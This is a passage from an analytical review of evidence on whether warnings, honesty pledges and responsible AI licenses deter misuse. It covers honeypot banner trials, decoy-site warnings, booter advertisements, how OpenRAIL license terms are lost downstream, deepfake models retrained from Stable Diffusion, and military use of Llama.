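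A rule that appears only in the terms can inform at most the 0.2% of people who open them. Based on the other rates from the project page, it would change the behavior of about six people in ten thousand. This estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone who opens the terms reads the relevant line.

Users who don't read the terms may still know a rule from elsewhere, such as a news story or a hosted model's refusal to help. Many would also guess that a company forbids fraud. But a developer who wants customers to know that they must not imitate real people without permission should say so on the screen where customers upload recordings.

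### Promises and pledges

A checkbox can also ask for a promise, such as "I will use this tool only for lawful purposes", in the hope that people who have just given their word will feel worse about breaking it. For several years the best-known evidence for this was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). It reported that people lied less on a form if they signed an honesty statement before filling it in rather than after. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first declared about 10% more miles driven, which would normally mean higher premiums. Government agencies began moving the signature line to the top of their forms.

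In 2020 Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included all the original authors, found no effect of signing first in five further experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct replication with another 1,235. The following year the blog Data Colada showed that the car-insurance experiment included fabricated data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

The failed replication concerns only where people sign. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a promise is better than no promise. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Participants saw one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven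 had no clear effect. Neither laypeople nor researchers who study dishonesty could predict which oaths would work best.

This is the most encouraging result for a checkbox, because the players stood to profit from lying, as many misusers do. The best oath nearly halved evasion and the weakest of the ten successful ones cut it by perhaps a quarter, so the invented figure of 25% for wavering users in the earlier example is not absurd, though it is probably optimistic. The sums were small, and the players chose minutes after taking the oath, whereas someone who ticks a box when downloading a model may not be tempted to misuse it until months later.

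A typical "I agree" box is also much weaker than an oath, since it refers to a long document that the user has not opened. A single sentence about the specific act, shown where the user performs it, would work better. For example, "Maria Lopez has given me permission to clone this recording" is harder to tick falsely than a general promise to obey the law. This is a reasonable guess from the oath research, which did not test it. Since experts were poor at picking the best wording, a hosted service should compare several versions in a randomized trial. Pledges also serve other purposes on the access forms of some AI models, which may check the user's identity too.

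### When the harm falls on someone else

Most of the evidence on warnings comes from cases in which the reader would be the victim, such as a person who may lose a password by ignoring a browser warning. Ignoring a warning about voice cloning may instead harm someone else. Self-interest gets people to wear gloves, but it gives a user no reason to avoid making a classmate miserable with a cloned voice, and it favors ignoring the warning if the user can collect money from the classmate's grandmother. Unlike a person splashed with a chemical, the user also gets no immediate sign that something has gone wrong.

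Alcohol labels are a partial exception, because in the United States they warn pregnant women about birth defects. Hankin and colleagues studied women at a prenatal clinic in Detroit after the labels appeared in 1989. Lighter drinkers drank slightly less, but there was no significant change among heavier drinkers, whose babies were most at risk. This is a favorable case for warnings, because most mothers care far more about their babies than a hobbyist does about the owner of a website.

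The findings probably apply best to careless users, who do not want to hurt anyone and so have reason to follow a warning once they understand the danger. A hobbyist who learns that listeners might mistake a parody for the real politician loses nothing by labeling it. The lessons about placing warnings well, making compliance easy and setting safe defaults should hold reasonably well for these users, though the effects may be smaller because people worry less about strangers' safety than their own.

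The product studies are a poor guide to how wavering users behave, and the oath experiment is a better one. It suggests that some people will give up a small gain when they have to state plainly what they are doing. Nobody has shown that this works when the gain is large. For people who have already decided to do harm, separate evidence is needed from warnings aimed at offenders, because such people usually understand the danger already and may be counting on it.

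A warning can also draw attention to what it discourages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) pooled research on notices that precede upsetting material and found that they either had no effect on whether people engaged with the material or, under some circumstances, increased engagement. Software warnings are only loosely comparable, but the finding gives makers a reason to be careful about how much detail they include. A notice in a voice-cloning program that users must have the speaker's permission tells careless users what to do, but adding a list of the frauds the program is well suited to also gives ideas to users who are tempted to misuse it.

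## Whether warnings stop people who intend harm

Someone who has just broken into a stranger's computer already knows that the owner would object, so they learn little from a warning. If it affects them at all, it must do so by making punishment seem more likely or by appealing to their conscience.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

Researchers at the University of Maryland used honeypots, decoy computers put online for people to break into, to test warnings on intruders. Each decoy rejected every password until an intruder had made a set number of guesses, then let the intruder in as if the last guess had been right. Software randomly assigned each decoy to show a warning at every login or no warning. The intruder could use the machine for 30 days while a hidden program recorded what they typed.

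In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested a long legal banner that prohibited unauthorized use, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and warned that the university monitored the system and might give evidence to the police. They ran two experiments, one with 86 decoy computers and 1,058 break-ins and another with 502 decoy computers and 3,768 break-ins. Intruders who saw the banner were no more likely than others to leave within five seconds, and they came back just as often, but their visits were shorter.

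START, a research consortium that helped fund the work, announced in *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner made intruders over 20 percent more likely to end a session sooner. In the same announcement, Maimon argued that a hacker who has five minutes instead of ten can do much less damage. The measured effect is probably smaller than his example suggests. If the banner raised the chance of leaving at any given moment by 20 percent, an average visit of ten minutes would shrink to a little over eight.

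*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a much shorter text: "This system is under continuous surveillance. All user activity is being monitored and recorded." Over seven months, intruders took control of 660 decoy computers and made 2,942 visits, an average of 4.48 per decoy with the banner and 4.44 without it. Wilson and colleagues also recorded whether intruders entered any commands, since they can't steal or damage much without doing so. Across all first visits, the banner made no significant difference to whether they did.

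Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, reanalyzed the data from the 502 decoys to see what intruders did once inside. They looked for commands that move around the system and commands that change file permissions, which control who can read or alter a file. The legal banner had no significant effect on the use of either type of command among intruders as a whole.

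| | Maimon and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Testa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 86, then 502 | 660 | The same 502 |
| Banner | Legal threat | Notice of surveillance | Legal threat |
| Did intruders leave at once? | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Did they come back less? | No | No | Not measured |
| Were visits shorter? | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Did they type fewer commands? | Not measured | Only in some groups | Only without administrator rights |

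### Did the banners work?

In 1975, the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence, in which fear of punishment keeps someone from committing a crime at all, from restrictive deterrence, in which the offender carries on but less often, more briefly or more cautiously. Maimon's group interprets the shorter visits as restrictive deterrence, although Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for it. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for rating crime-prevention programs, reviewed the same three papers and rated the banner "Ineffective". Its reviewers acknowledged that visits were slightly shorter, but concluded that the banner did not stop intruders from using the computers.

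Much of the disagreement is about whether to count effects that appear only in some groups of intruders. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers' Active Engagement* (2015) reports two such effects from the Wilson trial. Among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds on the first visit, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type commands. Among those who typed nothing on the first visit, 38% of the banner group and 47% of the others typed something on the second. But among intruders who had already typed something, the banner group was more likely to type on the second visit (67%, compared with 63% without the banner).

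These results are weaker than they look. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at login, but the banner may then affect who stays for 50 seconds and who types, so comparing only those people doesn't isolate the banner's effect. If the banner scared off some nervous people at once, for example, those who remained in that group would be bolder than those who remained in the other. START's brief attributes the first result to intruders who studied the banner longer and chose to leave, but nobody could see what they were reading.

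The subgroup finding by Testa and colleagues does not have this problem, because an intruder's account type is set before the banner appears. Intruders without administrator rights typed fewer commands when they saw the warning, but administrators, who could do the most damage, did not. One possible reason is that administrators can usually delete records, so a threat to record everything frightens them less. However, only 138 of the 553 incidents in the study involved accounts without administrator rights. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, notes that administrators who saw the banner were more likely to change file permissions.

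The harm that followed is a better test of whether shorter visits matter. In *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*, Sobesto (2015) counted 611 attacks that intruders launched against other computers from 2,914 decoys. Sobesto co-authored all three papers, and the count covers 19 months that overlap with the Wilson trial. Decoys with neither a banner nor visible monitoring software had 38.7 attacks per 100 machines, compared with 16.1 for those with only a banner. The difference comes from one machine in the first group, which launched 183 of the attacks. Without it, that group's rate drops to 13.0, lower than the rate for decoys with only a banner.

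Counting decoys instead of attacks avoids the distortion. Intruders launched at least one attack from 35 of the 1,510 decoys with a banner (2.3%) and from 51 of the 1,404 without one (3.6%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, but it is one of many possible comparisons, and Sobesto found no significant difference when comparing the four set-ups separately. The banner may have prevented a few attacks, but any effect was too small to show up reliably in almost 3,000 decoys.

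### When a warning makes offenders more careful

Restrictive deterrence does not always help the victim. Criminologists who study drug dealers and car thieves distinguish between committing fewer crimes and learning to avoid arrest, and a warning could encourage either. Maimon (2020) reports in *Deterrence in Cyberspace* that, in a later analysis of the Wilson data, intruders who encountered both the surveillance banner and real monitoring software were more likely to enter commands that erase their tracks. That would leave investigators with less evidence.

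In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) tested whether warnings made intruders on a university network in China more cautious. Intruders saw a moral appeal, a legal threat, an ambiguous threat or no message. The researchers expected threatened intruders to check sooner whether anyone else was logged in. Among 478 attacks, 62% of intruders who saw either threat began with such a check, compared with 61% of those who saw no message. Only one of 36 statistical comparisons was significant, and about two would be expected by chance alone.

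In a 2014 thesis, *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, Jones analysed the same Chinese data and found that the moral appeal deterred intruders, whereas both threats made them type more. The later paper counted 81 attacks by intruders who had seen the appeal and between 130 and 135 in each of the other groups. That is a large difference if random assignment produced groups of similar size. However, the data come from a single network, many intruders may not have understood the messages, and one person could have broken into several decoys. Still, the result is a reason for makers to test a moral appeal against the usual list of penalties.

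Threats sent directly to offenders have had clearer effects. *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters* (2020) reports a randomized experiment with emails to fraudsters who pretend to love their victims in order to get money. Those who received a deterrent message replied less often than those who received other messages, and wrote less when they did reply. But fraudsters ordinarily drop suspicious correspondents out of caution, and they could use the time saved on someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that they defrauded fewer people.

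### Intrusions that nobody is reading

A warning shown after a successful login won't deter a program that tries passwords on thousands of computers. Intruders typically had to make well over a hundred wrong guesses to get into a decoy computer at Maryland or in China, which few people would do by hand. People often log in later to use what the program found, but some of those visits are automated too.

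The time between keystrokes suggested that the intruders included both humans and programs, but Sobesto could not reliably tell which visits came from which. In a later data set, only about 8% of the 39,580 visits from the five countries with the most traffic contained any typing. Intruders who read the banner may not have understood it, since it was in English and many of the visits came from China and Romania.

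When many intruders are automated programs, a banner's effect on people can be hard to detect. Suppose programs make up four-fifths of intruders and a banner deters a quarter of the humans. The total number of intruders would fall by only 5%, which a trial of a few hundred computers could easily miss. CrimeSolutions is therefore right about what a system administrator should expect from a banner, but its rating is weaker evidence of how people respond to one.

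This matters for dual-use tools because the person who chooses and installs a voice-cloning program can usually read its notices. But once the program is running as part of an automated fraud operation, nobody needs to look at them again. The decoys also attracted people who break into whatever computer they can find. Maimon did not expect the results to apply to government and bank networks, which tend to attract more sophisticated hackers. Skilled intruders can also sometimes recognize a decoy, and may then behave differently.

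### Warnings before the first click

Warnings have worked much better on people who have not yet done anything illegal. Prichard and colleagues tested whether a message could turn people away before they looked for child sexual abuse material. They built a decoy website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, in which the performers are adults but look younger. Visitors didn't know the site was fake, and the researchers recorded only whether they tried to enter.

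In the first trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 419 people to one of four warnings or none. Without a warning, 73% tried to enter the site. The two most effective warnings were that police can trace a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and that the material might be illegal. Of those warned about tracing, 38% tried to enter. Warnings about harm to viewers or victims also reduced attempts, but by less.

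In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) tested a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants were aged 18 to 32. Of those who went straight to the site, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who first read a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. Adding an animation to the warning lowered the figure to 38%.

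A third paper compared threats with offers of help. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, found that three quarters of the people who saw no message tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. The deterrent message was the most effective, but the therapeutic ones were nearly as effective. Adding pictures didn't make the messages work better.

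CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", the opposite of its rating for the banners. The same service rated both sets of randomized trials, which makes the comparison useful, but the trials measured different things. Clicking on a decoy site is a small and legal act, and many of the people who turned back might never have looked for anything illegal. They also gave up almost nothing by turning back, since they could find legal pornography elsewhere within seconds. Nobody knows how many went to a legal site instead, or how many tried a more extreme one. Even with the best warnings, over a third of the people who saw them still tried to enter.

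### Warnings on working search engines

Pornhub has used a similar warning with real searches. From March 2022, people in Britain who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse saw a warning instead of results, and a chatbot offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, followed the project until August 2023. Searches for such material declined over the period. In 82% of the sessions in which a user triggered the warning once, there was no sign of another such search.

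Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and roughly 68 calls or chats. That is about one website visit for every 5,700 appearances, although a single user could have seen the chatbot many times. Even 68 conversations may be worthwhile, because the offense is serious and showing an additional message costs little.

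The evaluation can't show how much the warning's wording contributed. Pornhub had no randomly chosen group that saw ordinary results, and creating one would have been indefensible. The search returned nothing, so repeating it was pointless, and users who gave up may have gone to another site. The figures show what happened when a provider refused a request and explained why, much as a hosted AI model does when it declines to write malware and cites the rule against it.

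Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues ran a fairer test of wording in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. They varied the warnings on Ahmia, a search engine on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. The test lasted 140 days and covered almost 20 million searches. As the title indicates, the content of a warning affected whether people looked for help. This is encouraging for makers who can't identify their users, because people on Tor have little reason to fear being traced. But someone who looks for help could still keep searching.

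### Police advertisements for attack-for-hire customers

Booters are the closest case here to dual-use software. Their operators describe them as tools for testing servers, so a teenager who wants to knock a rival out of an online game can half-believe that buying an attack is legal. The National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements in 2017–18 to correct that belief.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American victims and found evidence that attacks on British victims stopped rising during the campaign. The data came from a network of sensors, computers that pose as the badly configured servers booters exploit to amplify their traffic. When an attacker tried to use a sensor, it recorded the victim's address.

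The comparison with the United States rules out explanations that would have affected both countries, such as a new attack technique, but not some other change in Britain, and there was only one campaign to study. The sensors also recorded where victims were, while the advertisements were targeted by where buyers were searching. The design therefore works only if British buyers mostly attacked British victims. This is plausible for quarrels between players of the same game, but if many buyers attacked foreigners, the true effect could have been larger or smaller than measured.

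The advertisements compare well with other police measures in the same study. News of court sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after Hack Forums, a large website for aspiring hackers, closed the section where booters advertised. They fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI and its partners took down a group of booters in December 2018. In Britain, attacks stayed flat for about six months, but the flat period ended soon after the advertisements did. That timing suggests the advertisements reached new customers one at a time and did not change what young people generally believed.

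It is harder to say which wording works best. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) reports a quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, on warning messages for potential offenders. Advertising platforms make such comparisons easy because they count how often people see and click on each version. Clicks are a poor measure of attacks, however, because someone who doesn't click may have closed the browser in alarm or gone straight to the booter below the advertisement.

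Police later put warnings on the booters themselves, replacing sites seized in December 2022 with a police notice. Vu and colleagues studied both that operation, which reduced attacks for some weeks, and a second round of seizures in May 2023, after which every seized booter returned, typically within two days, and attacks hardly fell. On underground forums, customers said they felt less safe, and some operators left the business. Because the notices appeared only when sites were seized, their separate effect is unknown. But the second round suggests that threats deter customers less when they can see that the sites quickly return.

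### Why some warnings worked better

The cases differ in when the warning appears, whether readers have reason to believe the threat, how committed they already are, and whether the text offers them something else to do.

| Warning | When it appears | Reason to believe the threat | Commitment of readers | Alternative offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on a decoy computer | After the break-in | Weak, since access continues | High | None | Shorter visits, no fewer |
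| Page before a decoy website | Before entry | Fairly strong, since police can trace connections | Mostly low | Help, in some versions | Up to about half as many tried to enter |
| Pornhub warning | At the search | Strong, since the site blocks the results | Mixed | Helpline and chatbot | Fewer searches, few calls |
| Police advertisement | At the search for a booter | Fairly strong, since it comes from the police | Mostly low | None needed | British attacks stopped rising |
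| Email to a romance fraudster | During the fraud | Moderate, since the sender has seen through it | High | None | Fewer and shorter replies |

How committed a person already is probably matters most to whether a warning stops them. By the time the Maryland banner appeared, the intruder had already broken the law and gained something by it, and leaving would not undo the offense. A person who reads a warning before entering a site can still turn back without having broken the law. Because the timing of a warning largely determines how committed its readers are, the effects of timing and commitment are hard to separate. A trial could do so by showing the same warning to some people before a break-in and to others afterward, but no one has run one.

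Credibility seems to matter too, though the evidence is less consistent. The message about tracing IP addresses, which was specific and true, was among the most effective in Prichard's first trial. The decoys at Maryland displayed warnings about monitoring, but nothing further happened for 30 days. An intruder who returned and found the same password still working could reasonably conclude that nobody was watching. But offers of help worked almost as well as threats in the 2024 paper, and the moral appeal on the Chinese network contained no threat. Some people apparently turn back because a message interrupts them and makes them think about what they are doing.

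How much it helps to offer an alternative is uncertain because it depends on the offense. People with a sexual interest in children may need treatment, which they can get through a helpline, while someone about to buy an attack on a classmate only has to close the page. Makers of dual-use tools will meet more people of the second kind, although a curious beginner may welcome a legal place to practice.

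### What a repository notice or model card can do

A notice in a software repository usually appears while someone is deciding whether to download a tool. This is earlier than the banner on a hacked computer, which helps with people who are only curious, but the notice may also appear weeks before the user thinks of a victim. The booter advertisements reached people who were about to buy an attack, while the same words on a download page would reach thousands of ordinary users. sqlmap's notice is better timed because it appears at every run, but regular users get used to it and stop reading.

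A model card is less likely to be seen, because many users never visit its page and another program downloads the model for them. Someone who makes a fake recording with a friend's ready-made app will not see the model developer's list of out-of-scope uses. The app's maker could show a warning before the user clones a first voice, which would be much closer to the conditions in Prichard's trials.

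Neither notice contains a believable threat from the developer. A university can monitor its own computers and the police can arrest a customer, but the developer of a downloadable program normally can't see who is using it. Pretending otherwise is a poor solution, because anyone can read the code of an open-source program and find that it reports nothing. The developer would do better to mention real enforcement by others, such as cases where police have traced and charged people for the same act. Beginners would also learn from this that the act is a crime.

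On a hosted service, a warning can meet all the conditions. The provider can show the warning when a customer uploads a stranger's voice, truthfully say that it keeps records, and offer a library of licensed voices instead. Prichard's results suggest that *e*, the fraction deterred in the formula for net effect, could reach about half for wavering users who have invested nothing. This fraction would probably be lower for real misuse, because a voice that would fool a particular person is harder to replace than one pornography site among thousands. None of these trials measured *d*, the fraction who do the same harm elsewhere.

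The Maryland decoys are the better guide to how determined users respond to warnings, but warnings are less likely to work on people using a downloaded tool. The intruders who cut their visits short were on someone else's machine, where an administrator might have noticed them at any moment, whereas a person running a voice-cloning model on a laptop at home doesn't have that reason to hurry.

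## Use limits in AI model licenses, and what happens to them downstream

Unlike a warning, a license at least formally binds someone who runs a model on a laptop at home, because permission to use the model depends on following the license's terms. Those terms are supposed to accompany every copy. If they did, the developer's limits would also apply to people the developer never meets, such as the customers of an app built on a retrained version of the model. Researchers have measured fairly well how far the limits are passed on, but they have hardly measured whether anyone obeys them.

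### What a responsible AI license contains

BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote a RAIL for its language model BLOOM in 2022. Related licenses cover StarCoder, a model that writes code, and several versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. These licenses belong to the OpenRAIL family and have much the same structure.

AI model licenses with use limits can still grant almost everything that an open-source license would. StarCoder's license, from the BigCode research project behind the model, lets users run the model without paying royalties, modify it and share commercial versions of it. As McDuff and colleagues explain, the "Open" in OpenRAIL means that people are free to use, change and distribute the model, subject to the license's behavioral-use clauses. Other Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) allow only research.

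AI model licenses that restrict use usually list the forbidden uses at the end. McDuff and colleagues compared seven responsible AI licenses in 2024 and sorted their clauses into 22 types. Almost all seven restrict discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while fewer mention medicine or the military. Nearly every clause is a flat prohibition, but a few have exceptions, such as one for supervised medical research.

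The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which covers some versions of Stable Diffusion, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, or lets others use it over the internet, to include the forbidden uses in their own agreement as "an enforceable provision". They can choose the rest of the agreement. In *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode explains that people may redistribute the model under any type of license that includes the use limits and doesn't contradict them. A company could therefore retrain StarCoder and sell the result under a closed commercial license, as long as that license also forbids making malware.

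It is much less clear who has to act when an end user breaks the rules. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, whether the company had to, or whether BigScience could sue the company if it didn't. The license requires each distributor to "require" compliance from its users but doesn't explain what that involves.

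The usual penalty for a breach is losing permission to use the model. Meta's license for its Llama language models, for example, lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. A company that hosts its model can close the user's account, but Meta has to rely on the user to delete their copy, and it is uncertain how far a court would help.

### Three clauses and their gaps

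BigScience's license for BLOOM forbids people to use the model to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others. Disparagement is much broader than defamation, which has a legal meaning. A critic who uses BLOOM to polish a scathing film review disparages the director. The words "otherwise harass" suggest that disparagement is forbidden only when it amounts to harassment, but a cautious publisher could not be sure.

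The license terms for code models ban generating or spreading malware, ransomware "or other content for the purpose of harming electronic systems". Suppose a penetration tester writes a harmless imitation of ransomware to see whether a client could recover from an attack. If "for the purpose of harming electronic systems" applies to the whole list, the tester has not broken the license. If it applies only to "other content", the license bans all malware, including malware written for defense.

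Another clause, included in every license made with an online generator that McDuff and colleagues run, forbids using a model for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. It gives the example of predicting that someone will commit a crime, but the wording also seems to cover a charity that uses a model to translate a refugee's statement for an asylum hearing.

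Vague clauses burden honest users more than dishonest ones. A hospital or a publisher may pay a lawyer to work out what "disparage" means, or choose another model, while a fraudster won't try to interpret the clause. BigScience advises people who think their forbidden use is harmless to contact the licensor of the model they are using. This is reasonable advice if the licensor is a research institute, but less useful if the model is a retrained copy of another retrained copy and its licensor is known only by a username. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), about 7% of Hugging Face downloads are of models that have been through at least two rounds of this kind of derivation.

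### How many models have use limits

Use limits spread quickly after 2022. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had a responsible AI license. The table shows the number of Hugging Face models with such a license and their share of all licensed models, according to the two papers by McDuff and colleagues.

| Date | Models with use limits | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
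| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 78,600 | 12.1% |

The 78,600 models with use limits are 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 models with a license, and less than 5% of all 1.7 million models. McDuff and colleagues call the 12.1% a share of "models", but it can't be a share of all 1.7 million, because their matching figure of 61.5% for open-source licenses would then be more models than had any license.

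McDuff and colleagues also mention in the 2025 paper that the share of licensed models with use limits had earlier grown to "over 20%", which refers to the 24.0% counted in January 2024. Between the two counts, the number of models with use limits nearly doubled while the number of licensed models almost quadrupled, so the share halved. Only about 8% of the roughly 476,000 licensed models added to Hugging Face in between had use limits. A change of definition can't explain the fall, because the 24.0% figure excludes more than 3,500 models under the Llama 2 license, which also has behavioral-use clauses.

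Many of these developers did not choose the limits. Image generators were the most common type of model with a RAIL in 2024 because so many people had retrained Stable Diffusion, whose license required them to keep the restrictions. The early growth is partly a sign that developers followed this requirement, at least among those who published their models on the same website.

Counting each model once also gives a hobbyist's image model the same weight as Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* weighted models by downloads and found that licenses with acceptable-use policies were gaining share while licenses that allow any use were losing it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found an acceptable-use policy for 21.2% of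 them, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses, which allow almost any use. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (O'Grady, 2026) scanned about 2.9 million models in May and found that almost 70% had no license. Among the rest, OpenRAIL was the third most popular license family, after Apache and MIT.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released well-known projects under responsible AI licenses. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One spoke of a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly" and said that writing a license was outside the team's expertise and budget. The online license generator is meant for such teams. In its first 14 months, people used it to create 308 licenses, each with ten compulsory clauses and up to fifteen optional ones. About a quarter of the licenses include the optional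 ban on deceiving others, and 19% include the optional ban on malware.

None of these figures measure whether users obey the terms. To address the lack of tools for tracking compliance, McDuff and colleagues suggest embedding a hidden fingerprint in a model, marking its output so investigators can trace it, or setting up a public forum for complaints. A large company might manage this, but a university group that releases one model a year probably has no one to review complaints.

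### Whether the label survives

Most people use models through applications, so use limits also have to carry over from a model to the software built on it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often this happens. They took models on Hugging Face that declare which datasets they were trained on, and searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for applications that call those models. They found 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, involving 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

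Jewitt and colleagues recorded the license label at each point in a chain and sorted the labels into seven categories. These include AI-specific licenses, such as OpenRAIL and the Llama license, and copyleft licenses, which require people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms. The researchers calculated how often each category of label survived in the 87,639 chains where all three items had a recognizable license.

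| Type of license | Part of the chain | Labels that survived |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | Dataset to model | 55.8% |
| AI-specific | Model to application | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | Dataset to model | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | Model to application | 39.0% |
| Permissive | Dataset to application | 95.1% |

Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used the StarCoder model and had a recognizable license, and 314 of them had dropped its AI-specific license label. Across all models with such a label, a permissive label replaced it 77.9% of the time.

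The 4.2% and 95.1% figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers one step and the second covers the whole chain. But no type of license with real obligations survived the whole chain more than 7% of the time, so a fairer comparison would give a similar result.

Programmers could produce roughly the pattern in the table without ever looking at the model's license. Many put an MIT or Apache license on everything they write, so permissive labels would survive by coincidence and most others would disappear. The table therefore doesn't establish that developers respect permissive licenses and defy restrictive ones. Copyleft labels survive more often between model and application, perhaps because programmers have known these licenses for decades and have software that warns them about conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues note that nothing equivalent exists for behavioral-use clauses.

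The figures also count chains rather than applications, so 4.2% is not the share of applications that kept the label. A model trained on ten datasets appears in ten chains for every application that uses it, which gives it ten times the weight of a model trained on one. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the sample favors popular models. Nobody knows whether developers who disclose their data are more careful about licenses than those who don't.

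The study's most important limitation is that it tracks license labels. An application's label normally describes the programmer's own code. If the application downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face when someone first runs it, the model keeps its original license even though the application has an MIT license. BigCode also allows any license that includes the use limits, so a company could meet its duty in its terms of service, which the researchers did not check. Some of the 314 applications may therefore comply with StarCoder's license. Someone could also use one of the seven applications that kept the label to write malware.

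The study does show that people who install an application will rarely find the model's rules there. This probably makes little direct difference, since few people open license terms. The omission matters more for the application's maker, who decides whether to add a filter or a warning and may never have noticed that the model came with conditions.

### Deepfake models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux

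The largest set of documented breaches involves deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of actual people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 image models on Civitai that users had tagged "Celebrity". These were downloaded almost 15 million times in total between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Users made most of these models by retraining Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs. Retraining could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

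In a closer study of about 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, Hawkins and colleagues identified 2,083 meant to depict real people, 96% of them women, and found no sign that any of these people had consented. Many of the Civitai models had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use.

It is harder to say how many of these models broke a license, because Hawkins and colleagues judged them against the hosting websites' rules, not the licenses of Stable Diffusion and Flux. The license for the early versions of Stable Diffusion bans harassment but doesn't generally require real people's consent. Publishing fake nude pictures of a classmate is surely harassment. A model that produces ordinary portraits of a film star may not be harassment, even though someone else can download it and make nude pictures that are. The clause that McDuff and colleagues put into every license from their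 generator would cover both cases, because it forbids imitating a person's appearance or voice without informed consent. Stable Diffusion's developers would have had clearer grounds for complaint if their license had included it.

Models that depicted real people made up 3.8% of the Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that the researchers checked on Hugging Face and 18.5% of those on Civitai. The underlying models had the same licenses on both sites, so the licenses can't explain the difference. The hosting sites' rules may explain part of it. Hugging Face forbids content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai at that time banned only suggestive depictions of real people and judged a model largely by its sample images. The difference may also come partly from the sites' audiences, because Civitai attracts image-making hobbyists and Hugging Face attracts programmers,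 or from the researchers' methods, because they selected models a little differently on each site.

The hosts also enforced limits. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of children. Civitai later banned models of real people, and thousands of them reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face. A licensor that wanted the models gone could have sent complaints to two websites instead of pursuing 2,804 uploaders. One uploader had published 975 of the models, so a few account bans might have slowed the supply. About half of the others had uploaded just one, and a refusal at the upload page would perhaps have discouraged some of them.

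### Llama in Chinese military research

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, on Llama 2, whose terms forbade military use. The researchers published a paper about ChatBIT in June 2024. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 in work on airborne electronic warfare.

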